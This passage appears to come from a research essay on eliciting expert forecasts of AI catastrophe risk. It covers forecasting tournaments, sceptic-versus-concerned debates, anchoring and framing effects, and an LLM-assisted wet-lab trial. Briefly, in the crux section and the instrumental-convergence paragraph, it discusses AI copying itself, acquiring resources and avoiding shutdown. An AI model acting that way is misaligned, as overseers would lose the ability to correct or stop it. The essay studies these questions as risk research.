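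This matters more when individuals' answers are far apart, and on biological risk they are very far apart. The institute later put a nearly identical question to another panel, of 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, report a median of 0.3% for the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028. A quarter of the panel answered 0.005% or less and a quarter answered 1% or more, so the upper quartile was 200 times the lower. With answers this scattered, the panelists' rank order could change considerably from one question to the next.

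A smaller exercise also found similar medians but conflicting individual estimates. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, modelled the risk that a lone attacker engineers a virus and starts an epidemic. Six subject experts and five superforecasters read a draft, then gave a range for each part of the model that they were 90% sure contained the answer. The group medians were close to Righetti's own estimates, perhaps partly because the participants had already read them. But on some parts of the model, two participants gave ranges that did not overlap, so at least one range had to miss the true value. Uncertainty also grew with each step towards actual harm. The typical range spanned a factor of about 10 for the number of people able to make such a virus, 100 for the yearly chance of an epidemic, and 1,000 for the expected deaths.

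One result in these studies does look repeatable. The 46 experts surveyed in 2025 and the later panel of 77 both had a median of 0.3% for the existing risk, despite the 200-fold spread within the second panel. The match is slightly weaker evidence than it seems, because the same institute ran both surveys, the later question also counted outbreaks that cause $1 trillion in damage, and some members of the second panel may have known the first panel's figure, which was already public. The match also covers only the starting risk. Parry and colleagues did ask their panel how the risk would change if AI gave novices more help in the laboratory, and the median rose to 0.7% for a fivefold improvement in the novices' success rate. Their report has no matching estimate for model safeguards and DNA screening, so the fall from 1.25% to 0.4% comes from the first panel alone.

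## Why do experts disagree, and does discussion bring them together?

Experts disagree about AI safety proposals partly because they disagree about the baseline risk, which limits how much any proposal can reduce it. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.1% will think even a perfect safeguard reduces it by at most 0.1 percentage points. If discussion brought experts' baseline estimates closer together, much of their disagreement about proposals would disappear. Researchers have twice had people with high and low estimates discuss the risk at length, and both times the two groups' estimates were still far apart at the end.

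### What a remedy is worth to a sceptic

Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), worked with 11 people who were very worried about AI and 11 who were not. Everyone estimated the chance that by 2100 AI causes an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. They then estimated it again, assuming that a particular event happens by 2030. The table gives each group's median estimate for four events that might make AI safer.

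| Event by 2030 | Concerned, if it happens | Concerned, if not | Sceptics, if it happens | Sceptics, if not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corporate investment in AI falls to a quarter of its 2021 level | 10% | 25.79% | 0.05% | 0.11% |
| AI regulation | 18% | 27.77% | 0.10% | 0.14% |
| An enforced international pause of at least six months | 9% | 21.75% | 0.09% | 0.10% |
| A theoretical solution to alignment that most people who have studied it accept | 2% | 23.82% | 0.10% | 0.10% |

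The concerned group and the sceptics disagree about how large the risk is, but they nearly agree on the proportion by which an investment collapse or regulation would reduce it. If investment collapses, the concerned group's risk estimate falls by about 16 percentage points and the sceptics' by 0.06, a difference of more than 200 times. As shares of each group's baseline, those reductions are 61% and 55%. For regulation, the shares are 35% and 29%.

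The baseline doesn't fully explain the disagreement, though. The concerned group expected a theoretical solution to alignment to remove over 90% of the risk, while the sceptics expected it to remove none, because they doubted that much about AI's behaviour can be predicted from theory.

These figures do not estimate what a policy would achieve. Rosenberg and colleagues believe most participants gave conditional forecasts in which a new law is also a sign that something alarming has happened. They also calculated the "if not" figures from the other answers instead of asking for them, and the rows compare medians, which may come from different people.

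### Four months of argument

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. About half were experts on threats such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics, and the rest were superforecasters. They forecast alone, then in teams of only experts or only superforecasters, then in mixed teams. Finally, they saw another team's forecasts and arguments. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the organisers designed this process to reward participants both for accurate forecasts and for explanations that improved other people's forecasts.

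The table gives the two groups' estimates for 2100. A catastrophe here means the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years. The figures for AI come from the AI experts alone, while those for all causes come from all the experts. Karger gave the all-cause figures in the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*.

| Outcome by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
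|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% | 2 |
| Catastrophe from AI | 12% | 2.13% | 6 |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% | 6 |
| Extinction from AI | 3% | 0.38% | 8 |

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's views. They think this would be puzzling if the participants had been weighing clues methodically, but less puzzling if people look for evidence that confirms what they already believe, especially when nobody will be able to prove them wrong. As evidence, they note that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the near future. That pattern alone is weak evidence, since anyone who expects the danger to arrive late would produce it. But the same people also overestimated how high other participants'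 long-range forecasts would be, which is harder to explain as a sincere difference about AI.

Some readers of the results suggested a simpler explanation, that the superforecasters may never have been properly exposed to the arguments for AI risk and too few of the experts may have been able to make them well.

### Two camps and eight weeks

Rosenberg and colleagues designed their study, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, partly to test whether discussion brings experts together. It was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out what evidence would change their minds. The study ran in April and May 2023, and the journal *Risk Analysis* published it in 2025.

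The researchers chose sceptics who had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament and had explained their reasoning well. Nine were superforecasters and two were experts. For the concerned group, they looked for safety researchers and well-informed generalists whom they expected to give an estimate above 10%, starting with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, the charitable funder that paid for the study. Sceptics and concerned participants held one-to-one video calls every two weeks, usually with a moderator, and had to summarize each other's views. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the study and the median concerned participant spent 31.

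| | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

The gap between the medians shrank by a fifth, but argument may have caused little of the change. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4. Five sceptics raised their estimates and four lowered them (a sixth raised theirs only to correct a typing error), and the sceptics' mean fell from 0.54% to 0.46%.

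The disagreement doesn't seem to come from misunderstanding. At the end, each side listed the best arguments for the other's position, and the lists largely matched what the other side had written for itself. The dispute also doesn't depend on whether a few people would survive somewhere remote. When the researchers asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, the two sides' medians were 32% and 1%.

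It is less clear how far this result applies to other experts. The sceptics still answered below 1% after the tournament, so the selection left out anyone whom four months of argument had persuaded. Undecided experts might well change their estimates more. In other fields, too, participants in adversarial collaborations seldom adopt the other side's view. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that about 34% of the scholars who had taken part in one described some change of belief, 24% described none, and 41% said it was complicated.

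### The search for a decisive question

The two camps also looked for cruxes, or questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change people's estimates for 2100. They and the researchers came up with about 250 ideas. The researchers turned the best into 33 questions to forecast in ten minutes each and four to forecast in about an hour each.

The best crux for bringing the camps together was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. For one typical pair, a sceptic at 0.2% and a concerned participant at 22.9%, the calculation goes like this. If the answer is yes, the gap between them grows from 22.7 to 30.3 points, because the concerned person becomes much more worried. If it is no, the gap shrinks to 19.2. The researchers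 combined the pair's own forecasts into a 22% chance of a yes, so the expected gap is

$$0.22 \times 30.3 + 0.78 \times 19.2 \approx 21.6.$$

The strongest question they found would therefore close about one point of a 23-point gap, or roughly 5%.

Some of this was unavoidable. A consistent forecaster's estimate today has to equal the average of the estimates they expect to hold later. A sceptic at 0.1% therefore can't expect more than a 10% chance of ever rising to 1%, because a 10% chance of holding a 1% estimate already contributes 0.1% to that average. Confident people cannot expect to change their minds much, however open-minded they are. The year 2030 is also a long way from 2100, and the researchers didn't ask how people would respond if several cruxes came out the same way at once.

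Learning whether at least three of five named alignment researchers had halved their own estimates of the risk by 2030 would push the camps further apart. The median concerned participant would lower their estimate to 6% if the researchers had and raise it to 32% if they hadn't. Of the nine sceptics who answered, seven wouldn't change their estimate at all. For each camp, the most informative question with a 2030 deadline was whether people like themselves would change their minds.

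### Disagreement about when, and about what counts

The camps were much closer on some other questions. Both thought it about 90% likely that by 2100 AI will outperform humans at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work. Rosenberg and colleagues also asked how likely it was that, within the next thousand years, humanity would go extinct, lose half its population or suffer a severe fall in well-being. The concerned group put the chance at 40% and the sceptics at 30%.

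| Period | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |

(The rows don't add up to the totals because they are medians.) The camps disagree partly about timing. The concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. But the definition of disaster also matters. For outcomes by 2100, the camps' estimates differ by a factor of more than 150 on existential catastrophe and by less than 5 on the wider set of outcomes. The camps would therefore start from much closer baselines when judging a proposal aimed at the wider set.

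The pace of progress has a similar effect on more recent estimates. The ninth wave of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a three-year survey of experts, superforecasters and the public, ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the median expert's estimate of the chance that AI directly causes the death of more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period.

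| AI progress up to 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow (AI is a capable assistant) | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid (AI matches or beats the best humans at mental and physical tasks) | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Two experts could accept every number in this table and agree that a safeguard would halve the risk up to 2100, yet disagree by a factor of five about how many percentage points of risk it would remove, because they expect different rates of progress. An expert who expects slow progress would estimate 1 point, while one who expects rapid progress would estimate 5.

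It isn't clear whether experts and superforecasters are still far apart. The median superforecaster gave a 70% chance that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050, and the median expert gave 62%, the reverse of the order the 2022 tournament would suggest. Both groups gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU will restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. However, the two groups also often agreed about near-term developments in 2022, when they disagreed about extinction and mass death. For the deaths of a tenth of humanity, the Forecasting Research Institute reports the experts' new medians without the superforecasters' for comparison. The experts' estimate has not necessarily fallen from the 12% of 2022, because the panel is different and each new number assumes a particular rate of progress.

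### Do the sceptics know less?

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) examined whether experts disagree because of what they have read. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, and 111 responded. Their beliefs fell into two clusters. One group saw AI as a controllable tool and tended to agree that it will have no goals of its own, that we can always turn it off, and that talk of catastrophe is overstated. The other group saw AI as an agent that may resist control.

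The "tool" group knew less about AI safety research. A basic idea in that research is instrumental convergence, the tendency of AI systems with very different goals to pursue the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. Of all respondents, 63% had never heard of it or knew only the name. Among people familiar with scalable oversight (ways of supervising AI that is more capable than its supervisors), 15% agreed that we can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that some scepticism comes more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it.

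The correlations are too weak for familiarity with safety concepts to explain much of the disagreement. Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with the belief that catastrophic risks are overstated, so it accounts for about 5% of the variation in that belief (0.23² ≈ 0.05). Causation could also run the other way, since people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it.

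Field ran a small experiment that could have separated the two. Each participant read one of four short texts, chosen at random. Three were warnings about AI or other technology, and the fourth was a news article that didn't mention existential risk. None had a clear effect on people's beliefs. But the reading took less than five minutes, and only 87 people got past it, or about 22 per text, which is too few to detect a modest change. The adversarial collaboration was a more demanding test of the same idea. Its sceptics read the standard arguments, questioned specialists from Google DeepMind and elsewhere, and could explain the opposing case. Their final estimate was 0.12%.

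### Priors and worldviews

Experts who have seen the same arguments may still disagree because they started from different priors, the probabilities they held before looking at the evidence. The mathematician Robert Aumann proved that perfectly rational people with the same prior can't disagree once their estimates are common knowledge. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* describes this result and calls the assumption of identical priors problematic.

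People with different priors can keep disagreeing even when they interpret every piece of evidence the same way. Suppose one person puts the probability of catastrophe at 25% and another puts it at 0.1%, and both see evidence they consider ten times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that isn't. The first person's odds rise from 1:3 to 10:3, a probability of 77%, while the second person's probability rises to 1%, so the gap between them roughly triples. Reassuring evidence of the same strength would instead lower the first person's estimate to about 3% and nearly close the gap.

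The camps disagreed about what the evidence means, though. A positive METR finding would raise the median sceptic's estimate from 0.1% to 1%. The median concerned participant's estimate would be 25% after a positive finding and 23% after a negative one. Some of the concerned group even thought a positive result would be mildly good news, because it would mean somebody was testing properly.

Rosenberg and colleagues trace the disagreement to broader differences in worldview. The sceptics expected the world to change slowly and distrusted long chains of theory. The concerned group started from the fact that the arrival of a more intelligent species, such as humans, has often wiped out less intelligent ones. One participant also noticed that sceptics multiply the probabilities of the steps that must all go wrong for humanity to die out, while concerned people multiply the probabilities of the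 steps that must all go right for it to survive. With five independent steps, each with a 50% chance, the first method gives about a 3% chance of extinction (0.5⁵) and the second gives about 97% (1 − 0.5⁵). The study doesn't establish where these habits come from, and "worldview" may partly be a label for disagreement that the other explanations don't account for.

Experts also disagree partly because they interpret the questions differently. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary asked whether "avoiding being deactivated" meant renting servers from several cloud companies or breaking into secure computing centres, which is far harder. A worried forecaster may picture the break-in, while a sceptic pictures the rented servers. Even the same group can give unstable answers. The researchers twice asked the concerned group to estimate the risk of existential catastrophe, assuming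 that AI had killed large and growing numbers of people in two separate events by 2030. The median was 37% when they had ten minutes to answer, which is above their starting estimate, and 17% when they had an hour, which is below it.

### Who becomes an expert

People who fear AI are more likely to take up AI safety as a career, so a panel of safety specialists could be alarmed even if studying the subject changed nobody's mind. In Field's survey, safety researchers' average agreement that catastrophic risks are overstated was 1.6 out of 5, compared with 3.3 for academics and 3.6 for people in industry. This gap is equally consistent with selection and with learning. Safety researchers were also only about a tenth of the sample, and most of them came from one fellowship programme. Telling selection from learning would require recording people's estimates before they enter the field and again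 some years later.

Superforecasters are also a selected group. They earned the title mainly on political questions that closed within two years, where it is usually right to assume that little will change. That habit may mislead them about a technology without precedent, or it may be what the specialists lack. Short-range accuracy doesn't show which is true. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups did about equally well on its 38 tournament questions, and that participants' accuracy did not correlate with their beliefs about existential risk.

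## How much do wording and suggested numbers change the answers?

Few experts have a ready figure for how much a safety proposal would reduce the risk from AI. When surveyed, they have to estimate one on the spot, and their estimate can depend on things unrelated to the proposal, such as a number in an earlier question or the format of the answer box. Psychologists call the influence of an earlier number anchoring. When two wordings with the same meaning get different answers, they call it a framing effect.

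### Anchoring

In 1974 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described an experiment in which participants watched a wheel of fortune stop at a number between 0 and 100. They said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25% among people who had seen the wheel stop at 10, and 45% among people who had seen it stop at 65. Paying participants for accuracy did not reduce the effect. The 20-point difference between the medians was 36% of the 55-point difference between the anchors (the numbers on the wheel).

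Tversky and Kahneman attributed anchoring to insufficient adjustment, in which people start at the anchor and move towards a better answer but stop at the first plausible one. Someone who finds anything between 25% and 45% plausible would stop at 25% when starting from 10%, and at 45% when starting from 65%. Fritz Strack and Thomas Mussweiler later proposed selective recall instead. To judge whether the true figure is above 65%, people consider whether it could be 65%, which brings to mind facts that fit a high figure. Those facts are still on their minds when they make their own estimate. Both processes can occur, and experiments by Nicholas Epley and Thomas Gilovich suggest that adjustment matters most when people supply the starting point themselves.

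The basic anchoring effect has replicated unusually well. In the Many Labs project (Klein et al., 2014), 36 groups of participants answered four anchoring questions, including one about the height of Mount Everest. All four showed a stronger effect than the original study had. The effect has replicated much less reliably for numbers that people only see in passing, without comparing them to anything.

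Expertise gives limited protection against the influence of suggested numbers. Gregory Northcraft and Margaret Neale had estate agents and business students value a house after seeing a high or a low asking price. The agents' valuations moved by 41% of the difference between the asking prices, and the students' by 48%, though the agents mostly denied that the price had influenced them. Some of that shift may have been reasonable, because an asking price carries some information about a house. Dice carry no information about the right prison sentence, but they still influenced German legal professionals in a later experiment. Before choosing a sentence for a shoplifter, the professionals rolled loaded dice. Those who rolled a 9 chose about eight months on average, and those who rolled a 3 chose about five. Suggested numbers have little effect on people who already know the right answer, but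 nobody knows how much a law would change the risk of an AI catastrophe.

### Wording effects in surveys of AI researchers

The best evidence on AI forecasts comes from AI Impacts, a research group that surveys people who publish at leading AI conferences. It randomly assigns respondents different versions of a question, so a large difference in answers between versions has to come from the wording. The latest survey with published results is from October 2023 and had 2,778 respondents (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*). The group ran the survey again in 2024, but Grace's *FAQ* (2025) still listed those results as "coming soon", and an April 2026 review, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, relies on the 2023 figures.

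| What differed | One version | The other version |
|---|---|---|
| Machines can do "every task" or "any occupation" (2023) | 50% chance by 2047 | 50% chance by 2116 |
| The same pair of questions (2022) | 50% chance by 2060 | 50% chance by 2164 |
| Asking for a date or for a probability (2016) | 50% chance within 40 years | 30% chance within 40 years |
| Extinction or similar from any AI advance, or only from failure to control AI (2023) | 5% | 10% |

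The survey's forecast date for machines doing every occupation was 69 years later than its date for every task in 2023, and 104 years later in 2022. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people can also do every occupation, and the occupations date should be no later than the tasks date. An occupation might be more than its tasks, because somebody has to coordinate them and take responsibility. A researcher at the Forecasting Research Institute, commenting under the forum post *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel”*, called the equivalence reasonably disputed. But the survey told respondents to think about feasibility and ignore adoption, which removes some of the obvious differences. The occupations question also came after questions about particular jobs, which may have reminded people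 of hard cases. Depending on which question they quote, people can cite the survey for a date within most readers' lifetimes or one in the next century.

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the paper on the 2016 survey, notes that the date and probability versions of a question are logically equivalent. If the median researcher expects a 50% chance within 40 years, a similar group asked for the chance within 40 years should also say about 50%. Their median was 30%. The researchers saw effects of this kind in all their prediction questions, and they averaged the two versions. Averaging is a sensible compromise when nobody knows which version is better, but it produces a forecast that neither version would have given.

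Some evidence favours asking for the value at a fixed probability over asking for the probability of a fixed value. In *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts*, Zhu, Petrov and colleagues (2024) had 1,147 people forecast in both formats. People who did well on some questions did well on others more consistently when they gave values for fixed probabilities. This shows that the format is better for telling good forecasters from bad ones, but it doesn't settle which format gives better answers.

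Answers to the extinction questions varied less. Three versions asked about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" from any AI advances, from any AI advances within 100 years, or only from an inability to control AI. The medians were 5%, 5% and 10%. The third version is narrower than the first, since losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause the disaster, yet its median was higher, perhaps because naming a cause makes the disaster easier to imagine. Still, a factor of two is small compared with the disagreements between experts, and Grace reasonably describes the result as robust across these versions. All three asked for a percentage, so comparing them can't show how asking for a percentage affects the answers.

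### Percentages and "1 in X"

The Forecasting Research Institute compared two answer formats in a survey of the public. College graduates first gave percentages, with a median of 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI. In a follow-up, respondents saw examples of known probabilities, including a coin toss, a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying from lightning, and a 1-in-10-million chance that a newborn becomes US president, and then answered by filling in X in "1 in X". The medians were now 1 in 15 million for extinction and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI. The median for extinction from any cause had fallen by a factor of 750,000, a far larger difference than any between panels of experts.

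The follow-up changed both the format and the examples. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* suggested separating the two by showing some people the rare examples as percentages and others common examples in "1 in X" form. *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* describes a different check, in which the institute removed the rarest examples and several people chose the lowest number still on the list. They seem to have been either anchoring or using whatever number was available to mean "very unlikely". If they were doing the latter, neither 5% nor 1 in 15 million should go into a cost-benefit calculation.

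At the time of that interview, in September 2024, the institute had not tried this on experts or superforecasters. Grace doubts that it undermines the AI Impacts results, for two reasons. First, a researcher who believes the risk is one in a million and feels obliged to enter a whole number would enter 0% or 1%, and it is hard to see why they would enter 5%. Second, researchers who have thought a lot about the subject give figures similar to or slightly higher than those of researchers who haven't. One would expect their figures to be lower if thinking about rare events reduced people's estimates. The first argument assumes that people start with a tiny number and round it. Karger gives an example which suggests that some don't: Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, wanted to give an optimistic answer about extinction from AI and said 15%. The second argument is stronger,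 although people who find the risk negligible have less reason to keep thinking about it.

*Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) warns that the "1 in X" format can also mislead readers, who may take 1 in 700 for a bigger risk than 1 in 500 because 700 is the bigger number. It recommends giving the same figure in several formats. This advice is for people who read statistics, not experts who supply them, but an elicitor could adapt it by telling an expert who enters 0.1% that this means 1 in 1,000 and asking whether that is what they meant. Frequencies can also be hard to imagine. In *How to Elicit Many Probabilities* (2013), cancer specialists struggled to picture a hundred patients with a particular combination of features, because the disease was rare. They also disliked marking probabilities on a line, and tended to space their marks to look neat.

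Researchers can test which format is more accurate by asking about rare events with known rates, such as deaths from lightning. Karger described an experiment of this kind, led by Pavel Atanasov, in which some formats were giving more accurate answers than others after a few hundred participants. A format that works for lightning may not work for AI, but its accuracy on lightning would be some evidence in its favor.

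### Anchors in questions about mitigations

A survey that asks for the risk without a mitigation and then for the risk with it gives each expert an anchor, namely their own first answer. Suppose an expert who had never written down a baseline would put the risk with the mitigation at 5%. The survey first asks for the baseline, and the expert says 20%. If that number has a pull of $a$ on the next answer, the expert reports a reduction of

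$$(1 - a)(p_0 - p_1).$$

With the pull from the wheel of fortune experiment, $a = 0.36$, the second answer rises from 5% to 10.4%, and the reduction shrinks from 15 percentage points to 9.6. An equal pull on every mitigation would make them all look less worthwhile without changing their ranking. Such a pull is plausible, but no experiment discussed here has measured it for AI mitigations, and an expert may also feel pressure in the other direction, to show that the mitigation makes a difference.

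It is probably better to ask experts for the probability of harm both with and without the proposal than to ask only for the difference. People asked directly about a change often answer an easier question about how good or bad things are now, as Comerford and Soll (2025) argue for judgments of trends. An expert asked how much audits would reduce the risk might similarly report how much they like audits. Asking only for the difference would avoid anchoring on a written baseline, but researchers can check for that anchoring, for example by reversing the order of the two questions for half the panel.

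The closest test of whether wording and suggested numbers matter is *Forecasting the Results of Experiments*, in which Dellavigna, Otis and Vivalt collected forecasts of how much real interventions would change outcomes such as school dropout and food consumption. They randomly varied whether forecasters saw small or large reference values, which units they used, and whether they typed a number or moved a slider. Most of these choices had little effect, which is fairly reassuring, though forecasts were higher when the slider had a wider range. These forecasters may have had firmer opinions than a panel on AI catastrophe would, because the interventions were familiar and their effects were about to be measured.

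A baseline stated by the organiser is more worrying than the expert's own, because it pulls everyone's estimates towards the same number. If every estimate moved 36% of the way towards that baseline, the variance between experts would fall by 59% (1 − 0.64²), even though nobody had learned anything. If each proposal comes with its own number, such as an earlier panel's estimate, this pull can also raise the intraclass correlation. The new panel would then agree with the earlier one partly because it had seen the earlier estimates.

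Delphi studies deliberately show experts their peers' answers. Those answers are evidence, so moving towards them can be reasonable, but the final ratings alone don't show whether experts moved for that reason or because of anchoring. A form that pre-fills an expert's previous answer may instead keep them close to it, though the size of that effect is also unknown.

The 2022 tournament, which began with private forecasts, gives a little evidence about anchoring. Karger reports that the AI experts' median forecast for extinction from AI fell from 6% to 3%. Anchoring on the superforecasters' lower numbers could have caused this, but so could persuasion or the news at the time. The superforecasters' median also fell, from 0.5% to 0.38%, and anchoring on the experts' higher figure can't explain that drop.

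Published estimates could anchor whole panels. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* describes how headlines in January 2024 reported the AI Impacts median as a 5% chance that AI wipes out humanity. Any expert surveyed since then may have had that number in mind. The headlines can't be the source of the number, because the median for "extremely bad outcomes" was already 5% in 2016, but they could still help to keep it there. The median would stay the same if experts' opinions were stable, or if they all repeated the last survey's figure. Showing the old figure to a random half of the next panel would help to distinguish these explanations.

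The way a scale defines its levels can also affect the answers. Saeri and colleagues note that small changes to their definitions of the harm levels could move some risks across the 10% line for catastrophe in their headline result. They also doubt that the harms they place at the same level are equally severe, since a permanent authoritarian regime shares a level with one million deaths but may be closer in severity to 100 million.

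### Precise scenarios and vague ones

The Delphi study left experts to imagine their own package of mitigations, but the first wave of the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel gave panelists three detailed scenarios for AI in 2030. Even in the slowest, AI handles about half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"* argues that, without an option for stagnation, panelists may take the lowest scenario as a floor for what is reasonable. One of the report's authors replied that panelists only had to pick the best match, and that more scenarios would tire people and make their answers worse. The author added that some panelists thought the slow scenario had already arrived. The critic is right that you can't measure a question's anchoring effect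 by asking only one version of it. The author said that the panel includes tests of framing and that the institute will share more about them.

Readers can also misinterpret the answers to a detailed question. Respondents estimated what share of the panel would choose each scenario in 2030, but the institute at first reported their answers as probabilities. Someone who is 51% sure that 30% of the panel will choose "slow" would answer 30%, and so would someone who is 99% sure. The institute corrected its report in December 2025.

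A suggestive detail adds an error that every expert shares, while a vague scenario mainly adds noise, which a larger panel can average out. But the average answer to a vague question doesn't describe any policy a government could adopt. Organisers can often avoid most of both problems by naming the measures exactly and leaving out numbers that aren't part of them. For example, "Companies must screen orders for synthetic DNA" specifies the measure without hinting at how well it works.

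### Remedies

Asking people for private estimates before any discussion or feedback takes little effort and records what they thought before they saw the group's number. They may still change their estimates afterwards, but the record makes the change visible, as in the tournament. Private estimates don't reduce the influence of a number suggested in the question itself.

Some procedures, such as the IDEA protocol, ask experts for the lowest and highest plausible values before their best guess, so that they think about a range before settling on a number. The evidence for this order is weak. David Mandel and colleagues compared it with asking for the best guess first, in three experiments with 550 people, and found no significant overall difference in eight of nine tests. The bounds are still useful because they show how unsure an expert is.

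Asking for a whole distribution has better support. In *Lay understanding of probability distributions*, Goldstein and Rothschild controlled the information people saw, so each question had a known right answer. People who drew the whole distribution on a screen were more accurate than people who stated its average or range directly. However, they were describing numbers they had just seen, which is easier than predicting the future.

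Thinking of reasons why the anchor is wrong also reduces its effect, as the selective recall account predicts. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer asked car experts to value a used car after hearing a high or a low price, and the price influenced their valuations much less if they first had to think of arguments against it. Panel members could likewise think of arguments against a published risk estimate before giving their own.

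Only random assignment of question versions directly measures how much anchoring remains after these remedies, but it needs many people. If experts' answers have a standard deviation of 27 percentage points, as for dangerous capabilities in the Delphi study, splitting 76 experts into two halves gives a standard error of $27 \times \sqrt{2/38} \approx 6$ points for the difference. A wording effect smaller than about 12 points could then go unnoticed. With 2,778 respondents, that threshold falls to about 2 points. The organiser of a small panel can instead ask everyone both versions some weeks apart, as Zhu and colleagues did with their two formats, but people may remember their first answer.

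Survey reports should show how much the wording changed the answers alongside the result. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* suggests giving readers a range for full automation, 2048 to 2103, instead of one median year. For a mitigation, a separate result for each wording is more useful than a combined range. If one wording gives a risk reduction of 8 points and another gives 3, a funder who would pay for a 3-point reduction can go ahead, but a funder who needs 5 can't decide from the survey.

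Publishing every answer to each version of a question also helps, because a few people can produce most of an average effect. Earlier experiments showed that people judge an outcome less likely after learning the small probability of each path that leads to it. *Who shows the Unlikelihood Effect* (Ingendahl, Woitzel and Alves, 2024) reanalysed the data and found that much of the effect came from a small group who gave extremely low answers. It also tested whether those people had misread the question.

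## Have experts predicted correctly which interventions work?

Nobody will ever observe how much a safety law lowered the risk of catastrophe, but experts also predict the results of experiments, which are known within months. The experiment closest to AI safety took place in a biology laboratory in the summer of 2025. It tested access to AI, which is a suspected cause of harm rather than a safeguard, but forecasters still had to do what they do when judging a safeguard, which is to give one probability with the intervention and another without it.

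### Novices, chatbots and a virus

Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, recruited 153 people with at most two weeks' experience of the relevant laboratory work, most of them undergraduates. It randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading language models of the time, with safety filters switched off, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. Participants could work in the laboratory for four hours a day, five days a week, for eight weeks.

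Participants in Hong, Kleinman and colleagues' (2026) study, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, had little other help. Staff set goals but gave no instructions, and participants had to pick the right materials from an inventory that also listed irrelevant ones. Three core tasks together stood in for making a virus from its genetic sequence: keeping human cells alive over several generations, assembling pieces of DNA, and getting cells to produce a virus common in gene therapy. Staff assessed the samples without knowing which group had produced them.

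Before the results were out, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel of 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists what share of each trial group would complete all three tasks. The table gives the median forecasts from Parry and colleagues and the success rates that Active Site assumed when it planned the trial.

| | Internet only | Internet and AI | Difference in percentage points | Ratio |
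|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active Site's planning assumption | 18.8% | 40.4% | 21.6 | 2.1 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 10 | 1.3 |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 8 | 2.0 |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | 15 | 2.3 |
| Result | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 5.2% (4 of 77) | −1.4 | 0.8 |

The panel clearly overestimated how many novices in the group with AI would succeed. It forecast 27%, or about 21 of the 77, but only four did. Its 12% forecast for the other group may have been accurate, since five successes among 76 people are compatible with a true rate of about 2% to 15%.

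Whether the panel was wrong about the effect of AI depends on whether the effect is stated in percentage points or as a ratio. The measured difference was −1.4 percentage points, plus or minus about 7.5, so the forecast of 15 is far outside the plausible range. The forecast is within the plausible range when the effect is stated as a ratio. Hong and colleagues' 95% interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the trial doesn't rule out that AI doubles a novice's small chance of success. So few people finished that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

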